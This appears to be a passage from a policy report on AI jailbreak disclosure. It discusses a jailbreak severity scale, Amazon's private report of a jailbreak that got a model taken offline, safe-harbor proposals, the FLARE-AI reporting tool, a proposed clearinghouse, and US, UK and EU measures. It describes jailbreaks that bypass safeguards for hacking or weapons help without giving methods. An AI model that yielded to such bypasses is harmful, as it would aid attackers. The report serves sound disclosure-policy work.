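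Amazon's jailbreak is also hard to score for discoverability. In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the finder as "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG", which suggests a score of zero. But if Moussouris is right that the requests were ordinary defensive ones, other people could easily have stumbled on the same method, and the score should be full. A trusted reporter's silence reduces the risk only if nobody else is likely to find the method.

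The severity test that CNAS proposed while Fable 5 was still offline has a similar axis, called diffusion, which distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt. That would give finders some credit for withholding the exact wording. Anthropic's summary of its own axis doesn't mention such credit. CNAS also asks whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or for long tasks that the model carries out by itself. That matters for hacking because an attack usually takes many steps.

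### Has anyone used it?

Ratings of real jailbreaks on the CJS scale are hard to find. Anthropic's published examples are hypothetical or historical, and neither the government nor another developer appears to have adopted the scale publicly. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) introduced a separate four-level scale that rates the request rather than the jailbreak, by estimating how much more work it would take to turn the model's answer into an unauthorized attack. This scale would be useful for judging a case like Amazon's exploit demonstration. But a high "weaponization" score on it means that the answer is close to a finished attack, while on Anthropic's scale it means that using the jailbreak takes little skill with AI models.

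The most detailed criticism comes from Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security. It compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, and they prioritized badly because the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a vulnerability or whether it is in an important system. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach. Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, because a jailbreak that is a minor problem in a customer-service chatbot is a serious one in an AI agent that controls a company's servers.

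He also objects that the companies writing the scale are the ones whose models it would rate. He would rather an independent body did the work, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets security standards. He helped found OWASP's own AI scoring project, so he isn't impartial, but his objection is still a good one. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about the facts a rater would need to apply the scale, and a shared scale doesn't help much if the two sides can't agree on what the jailbreak unlocked.

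### Who had the information

The two disclosures reached very different people.

| | Pliny's claim | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could read it when everyone else could | Probably had it first, by a couple of days |
| US government | Could read it on X | Heard from Amazon's chief executive |
| Other developers | Could read it on X | No public sign that Amazon told them |
| Outside experts | Could examine the screenshots | Apparently one, whom Anthropic chose |
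| The public | Could read the claim and Anthropic's denial | Got descriptions, mostly from people with a stake in the dispute |

Outsiders could argue about Pliny's screenshots, but Amazon's report, which had much larger consequences, stayed private. That kept the method from attackers, as a private report should, though it also meant that hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because of a finding that almost nobody outside the dispute could check. Anthropic could have helped by letting several experts read the paper, including some inclined to side with the government.

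Other developers had a stake as well. Anthropic says that GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, so the finding concerned behavior that Anthropic blocked and OpenAI apparently allowed, not quite a transferable flaw. Amazon or Anthropic could have shared the finding through the Frontier Model Forum, but it isn't known whether either did. OpenAI couldn't see into Anthropic's talks with the White House while its own next model, GPT-5.6, was on hold, according to Axios, so it couldn't learn from those talks what the government would accept.

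0DIN, a bug bounty program for AI, claimed that it already had eleven other jailbreaks of the same model when Amazon's made the news. It isn't clear how serious they were or how many Anthropic knew about. If the claim is right, the government reacted to the one that a chief executive happened to mention on the phone, which is a poor way to identify the most dangerous jailbreak.

The case also gives companies a reason to be careful about whom they let test their models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, yet its report helped take Anthropic's best product off the market. A competitor with worse motives could try the same thing. The obvious defense is to restrict testing to partners who promise not to talk to officials, but the government would then know less about dangerous flaws.

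By contrast, Anthropic has publicly promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, to let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response, and to take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that a June executive order set up. In that announcement, it did not promise to warn other developers. They still learn of jailbreaks mainly through the Forum's voluntary agreement, so US officials may now hear about a Claude jailbreak before a competitor whose model has the same weakness.

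## Which changes have been proposed or built, and which problem does each address?

Anthropic's promise to alert the US government does little to help an outsider who finds a jailbreak. Most changes meant to help outsiders either protect them from punishment or get their reports to more of the people who need them. Few do both, and several have been proposed but not built.

### Safe harbor

In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises, which they summarized for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research, for example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the DMCA. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or slow down the researcher's account. Both would cover tests for any output that the company's terms prohibit.

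Researchers would need the technical promise more often, because a ban is much more likely than a lawsuit. But the legal promise would also make it harder to prosecute good-faith testing, because liability under Section 1030 depends on whether the person had authorization, and the company would have given it publicly. The promise would cover only the company's own systems.

In return, researchers would have to obey the law, follow the company's disclosure policy, protect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. To claim the protection, they would have to show afterwards that they had met these conditions, which someone who had sold a jailbreak couldn't do. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) also made this argument to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research, but not AI safety research.

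People disagree about who should decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved that decision for themselves. Under the safe-harbor proposal, a researcher could defend their conduct in court, which is fairer but expensive. The bug bounty company HackerOne states in its terms that no company should decide alone, and that if the two sides disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. It doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute if they still disagree.

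The most serious objection to a safe harbor is that misusers will claim to be researchers. Suppose a company has banned 10,000 accounts for asking about weapons, 100 of them belong to researchers, and everyone appeals. If the reviewer recognizes 90 percent of the researchers and believes 5 percent of the others, the company restores 90 researchers and 495 people who may be dangerous. If the company accepts only evidence from before the ban, such as a filed report or a university's record of the project, the reviewer might believe only half a percent of the others, or about 50 people.

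This objection applies mainly to the technical promise. A company that has promised not to sue good-faith researchers can still sue an impostor, because a court can examine the facts later, but restoring an impostor's account immediately gives back the dangerous tool. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues recognized this difficulty and suggested that someone might have to review researchers in advance, or at least when a company suspends them unfairly. They thought independent third parties could help.

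### Who has adopted a safe harbor?

In 2024, only OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere had partly made this change. OpenAI had widened its legal promise. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if the researcher disclosed any flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, which presumably stop it from closing an account over the research, though HackerOne doesn't spell this out. The safe harbor covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks. This closes a gap in the Justice Department's 2022 policy,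 which doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to HackerOne's chief legal officer in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026).

Adoption is harder to assess because HackerOne puts a badge on the page of each program that adopts the safe harbor but doesn't list the adopters in its terms. No leading developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the safe harbor. Anthropic already runs its bounties on HackerOne, so it could adopt the AI safe harbor by changing a setting. OpenAI runs its security program on a rival platform, Bugcrowd, and would have to make its own promise. CyberScoop asked both companies for comment and got no reply.

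HackerOne's older safe harbor, for ordinary security research, dates from 2022 and applies to new programs by default. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent, had adopted it. The figure may not be exact, because it comes from the maker of an automated hacking tool, whose post describes a HackerOne rule change in the past tense but is dated five days before it. If the figure is roughly right, companies will probably be slow to adopt the AI version, which they have to choose for themselves.

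### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues released in July 2026, starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine which ones come next, so a parent reporting a wrong medicine dose doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. If someone answers yes to the third, the form directs them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report, because sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

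After that, the form requires only six fields, far fewer than the companies' and coordinators' separate forms require in total, though reporters can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report, a file that labels each fact in a standard way so that a recipient's software can sort it. It then suggests recipients based on the affected models. Someone whose jailbreak works on Claude and Gemini would see Anthropic and Google selected, along with coordinators and incident databases. The finder can change the list, or download the report without sending it to anyone. Some of the databases are public, so a finder with a working jailbreak has reason to check the list carefully.

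Only part of this works so far. At the launch, Zhu and colleagues called the tool a demo and said that delivery was "not fully active", with only a few organizations receiving reports. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the tool sends submissions directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that doesn't oblige them to read the reports it sends. A finder who needs a particular company to see a report should also send it to that company directly.

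No count of the reports filed through FLARE-AI appears to be public. The tool doesn't store reports on its servers by default, so its makers may not have a complete count either. They watched security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found, then clarified confusing wording and added missing options. This is evidence that people can use the form, but not that more people will report flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave that question, and whether companies respond faster, for future research.

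FLARE-AI also doesn't settle when a finder may publish. In their own comparison of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues credit it with anonymity and coordination, but not with a path to public disclosure. A finder who sends the same report to six companies may find that they disagree about when it can be published.

### Floods of weak reports

Easier reporting also makes it easier to send worthless reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that tools like FLARE-AI could be flooded with reports, many of them not serious. Software maintainers already have this problem. According to pwnkit, the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program, decided to end its bounty because of poor AI-written reports, some of which described functions that didn't exist. Pwnkit also reports that HackerOne now penalizes misuse of AI in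 reports with a final warning, then a 12-month suspension, then a permanent ban.

Sending one report to many recipients multiplies the work of checking it. Suppose finders send 1,000 reports a month, 20 of them serious, and each report takes half an hour to check. One organization could check them all in 500 hours. If six developers each checked every report, they would spend a total of 3,000 hours finding the same 20 jailbreaks. A standard format helps software remove duplicates, but someone still has to try the jailbreaks, and a fabricated report can be as well formatted as a real one.

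If only 20 of 1,000 reports are serious, it makes sense for one competent body to check them before passing them on. Closing the channel would make developers miss the 20 serious reports too. Penalties for sending junk suit a bounty better than an anonymous form, where a banned person can keep sending it.

### The proposed jailbreak clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do that checking. A finder who discovered a jailbreak affecting Claude and Gemini would prove their identity and submit it once, at any time of year. The clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak using a rubric written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether the dangerous answers were accurate. It would then notify Anthropic, Google and the relevant government bodies at the same time and start an embargo.

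After the embargo, the finder could publish a general account, with credit, and collect a bounty funded by the participating developers. The clearinghouse would publish the number and severity of jailbreaks reported for each model and how long the repairs took. This would embarrass developers that were slow to act on reports, without revealing any jailbreak method.

CERT/CC already does some of this, and it has handled jailbreaks that affected several companies. But it doesn't pay finders, and its expertise is in software, so it would need outside help to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave present their clearinghouse as an extension of CERT/CC's approach and call FLARE-AI a first step towards it. They haven't named anyone to run the clearinghouse or proposed a budget for it.

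A clearinghouse would have to store dangerous material, because it can't grade a jailbreak without seeing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. It would have to keep these for a long time, and they could stay dangerous because small changes can make an old jailbreak work again. FLARE-AI mostly avoids this problem by leaving the report with the finder, although Longpre and colleagues still warn that collecting information about flaws in one place could attract attackers.

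Developers already risk theft of the jailbreaks they keep and share, but a clearinghouse would be a more attractive target because it would hold methods that work on every company's models. It could limit the damage from a theft by deleting the harmful answers after grading and storing prompts separately from finders' names. The public statistics don't require the answers or the names.

Identity checks would keep out some impostors, but a finder who fears prosecution would have to hand over their name along with evidence that they broke a company's terms. Funding from developers could also become a problem if a company threatened to leave over a harsh grade. Fixed yearly contributions would help, since a company couldn't save money by disputing a particular case.

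The clearinghouse also couldn't make a developer repair anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it could eventually give governments a basis for mandatory deadlines. Until then, a company that ignores emailed reports could ignore the clearinghouse too, although its inaction would be public.

They also list changes that each developer could make now. An NDA could allow participants to warn governments and other affected companies. A developer could publish its grading rubric and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A senior executive would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published totals would include those decisions. None of this needs a new institution, and Anthropic's cyber program already does part of it.

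### The House bill

Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act on June 18, 2026. It would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, to run a voluntary reporting program for AI flaws and either create a national database of those flaws or adapt an existing one. Ross's office compares the plan to the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs for software.

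The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would cover jailbreaks. Its definition of a flaw follows Longpre and colleagues' almost word for word. Members of the FLARE-AI team consulted on the bill, according to Knight. Under the bill, NIST would gather companies, academics and others to agree on definitions, ways to measure severity, and norms for when to make a flaw public. A university could run the database, so Carnegie Mellon, which houses CERT/CC, would presumably be eligible.

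The bill contains no safe harbor, no deadline for repairs, and no duty for developers to accept outside reports or forward them to competitors. The amended text also authorizes no money for the work. Its sponsors describe a program through which AI developers can disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The text also mentions academics, nonprofits and civil society, but if mostly developers took part, the program would do little for an outsider who finds a jailbreak and has nowhere to report it.

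A public database would also need different rules for jailbreaks than for software bugs, since it couldn't safely list the prompts. The bill leaves these choices to NIST and the people it consults, so passing it would not settle what the database would contain. NIST would have three years to report to Congress.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0. A copy of PolicySoup's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) from early August still listed it at the committee stage. A similar bill didn't pass in 2024. Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) shows that the committee approved it by voice vote but lists no vote by the full House. The new bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

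A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would make some reporting mandatory. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers of the most capable models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including security breaches and capabilities that could help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Careless companies could not opt out, as they can with voluntary programs. But the duty would fall on developers, not outside finders, and it could give companies another reason not to open a channel for jailbreak reports. Also requiring companies to accept and acknowledge outside reports would reduce that incentive.

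### Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the US Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm the findings and help distribute patches, not to handle jailbreaks. In July 2026 the White House launched it as Gold Eagle, a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon (Gold 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

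The Amazon case shows that Gold Eagle's mandate does not cover jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model finds a hole in a bank's software, the hole belongs in Gold Eagle because it is a software vulnerability, but section 2(d) does not cover the jailbreak, which is a flaw in the model's safeguards. The government could presumably extend the mandate, but it would then need people who can test models and rules on who else may see the jailbreak method.

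Many of those rules, which an embargo depends on, are missing even for software. The administration hasn't said which agency runs Gold Eagle day to day or how it will protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the administration also hasn't said how long findings will stay within the program, or whether a participating software company may share them with its customers.

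Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and companies that share information now face more legal risk unless Congress has renewed the main federal protections for sharing cybersecurity information. Those protections were authorized only until September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had overpromised, but said Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.

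Independent jailbreakers might also hesitate to send the government their findings, since the same order tells prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking.

### The UK and the European Union

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published a joint post on adapting vulnerability disclosure to "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks. They saw value in programs that invite outsiders to report bypasses, including programs that pay for reports, partly because developers would keep learning about weaknesses after release. They also warned that sorting the reports takes a lot of work and that such a program can't make up for poor underlying security. The post is only advice, so developers such as Google can ignore it. Neither agency appears to forward the public's jailbreak reports to the companies affected.

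The EU has binding rules, but they mostly concern harm that has already happened. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them against attacks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that learns of a jailbreak for chemical weapons therefore doesn't have to report it as an incident if nobody has used it to cause harm. Article 73 separately requires reporting for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but the main rules for those systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

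The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more useful to researchers. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions similar to those in the 2024 proposal, such as protecting users' data and not using their findings to make threats. These companies can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase a serious risk.

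Thirty business days is six weeks, about the same as CERT/CC's original 45 days. The exception makes sense for jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons, but the company will usually be the first to judge whether it applies. The protection covers evaluators to whom the company has granted access, who already have a contact there, but it doesn't clearly cover a hobbyist with a paid account. That gap may explain how OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the code and still run biology bounties whose NDAs have no end date. Google signed too, SpaceXAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

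The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to name a team to act as an intermediary between people who find vulnerabilities and the companies responsible. People can report to this team, anonymously if they ask. Lawmakers had software and networks in mind, so a national team might decide, as Google and Meta do, that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability.

### How the remedies compare

The table scores each remedy from 0 (would do almost nothing about the problem) to 3 (would remove most of its cause) on each of the three problems that Longpre described in 2025. The scores are rough judgments and assume that each remedy works as intended and that the main developers take part, which is generous for most of the remedies.

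| Remedy | Public posting of methods | Reports to only one company | Secrecy out of fear | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and technical safe harbor | 1 | 1 | 3 | HackerOne offers a version, with no known adopters among leading developers |
| FLARE-AI | 1 | 3 | 1 | Demo, with delivery to a few organizations at launch |
| Independent jailbreak clearinghouse | 2 | 3 | 1 | Proposal |
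| Narrower NDAs and published rubrics | 2 | 2 | 1 | Anthropic does part of this for cyber jailbreaks |
| House bill on AI flaws | 1 | 1 | 0 | Approved by committee, with no floor vote found |
| Gold Eagle | 0 | 0 | 0 | Operating, for software vulnerabilities |
| UK advice on safeguard bypasses | 1 | 0 | 0 | Published, not binding |
| EU code of practice | 1 | 0 | 1 | Applies to companies that signed |

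No remedy scores 3 against public posting, because some people who post jailbreaks don't want them fixed. A clearinghouse that offers credit, payment and a publication date might win over the finder who turned down an NDA, but it would have little to offer Pliny. A safe harbor scores 1 because a few people may post anonymously to avoid putting their names on a private report.

A safe harbor also gets a 1 for the problem of reports going to only one company, because finders who test other companies' products to learn whom to warn can lose more accounts. The clearinghouse could do that testing instead, with the developers' permission.

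The order in which companies adopt these remedies matters because, without a safe harbor, a person who uses FLARE-AI to warn six companies under their own name gives all six evidence that the person may have broken their rules. Someone who reports to a single developer risks only one account. Reporting anonymously removes most of that risk, but an anonymous finder is harder to pay, credit or ask for details when the jailbreak fails on the first try. A company that starts accepting FLARE-AI reports could solve this for its own products by promising not to ban people for the tests they describe.
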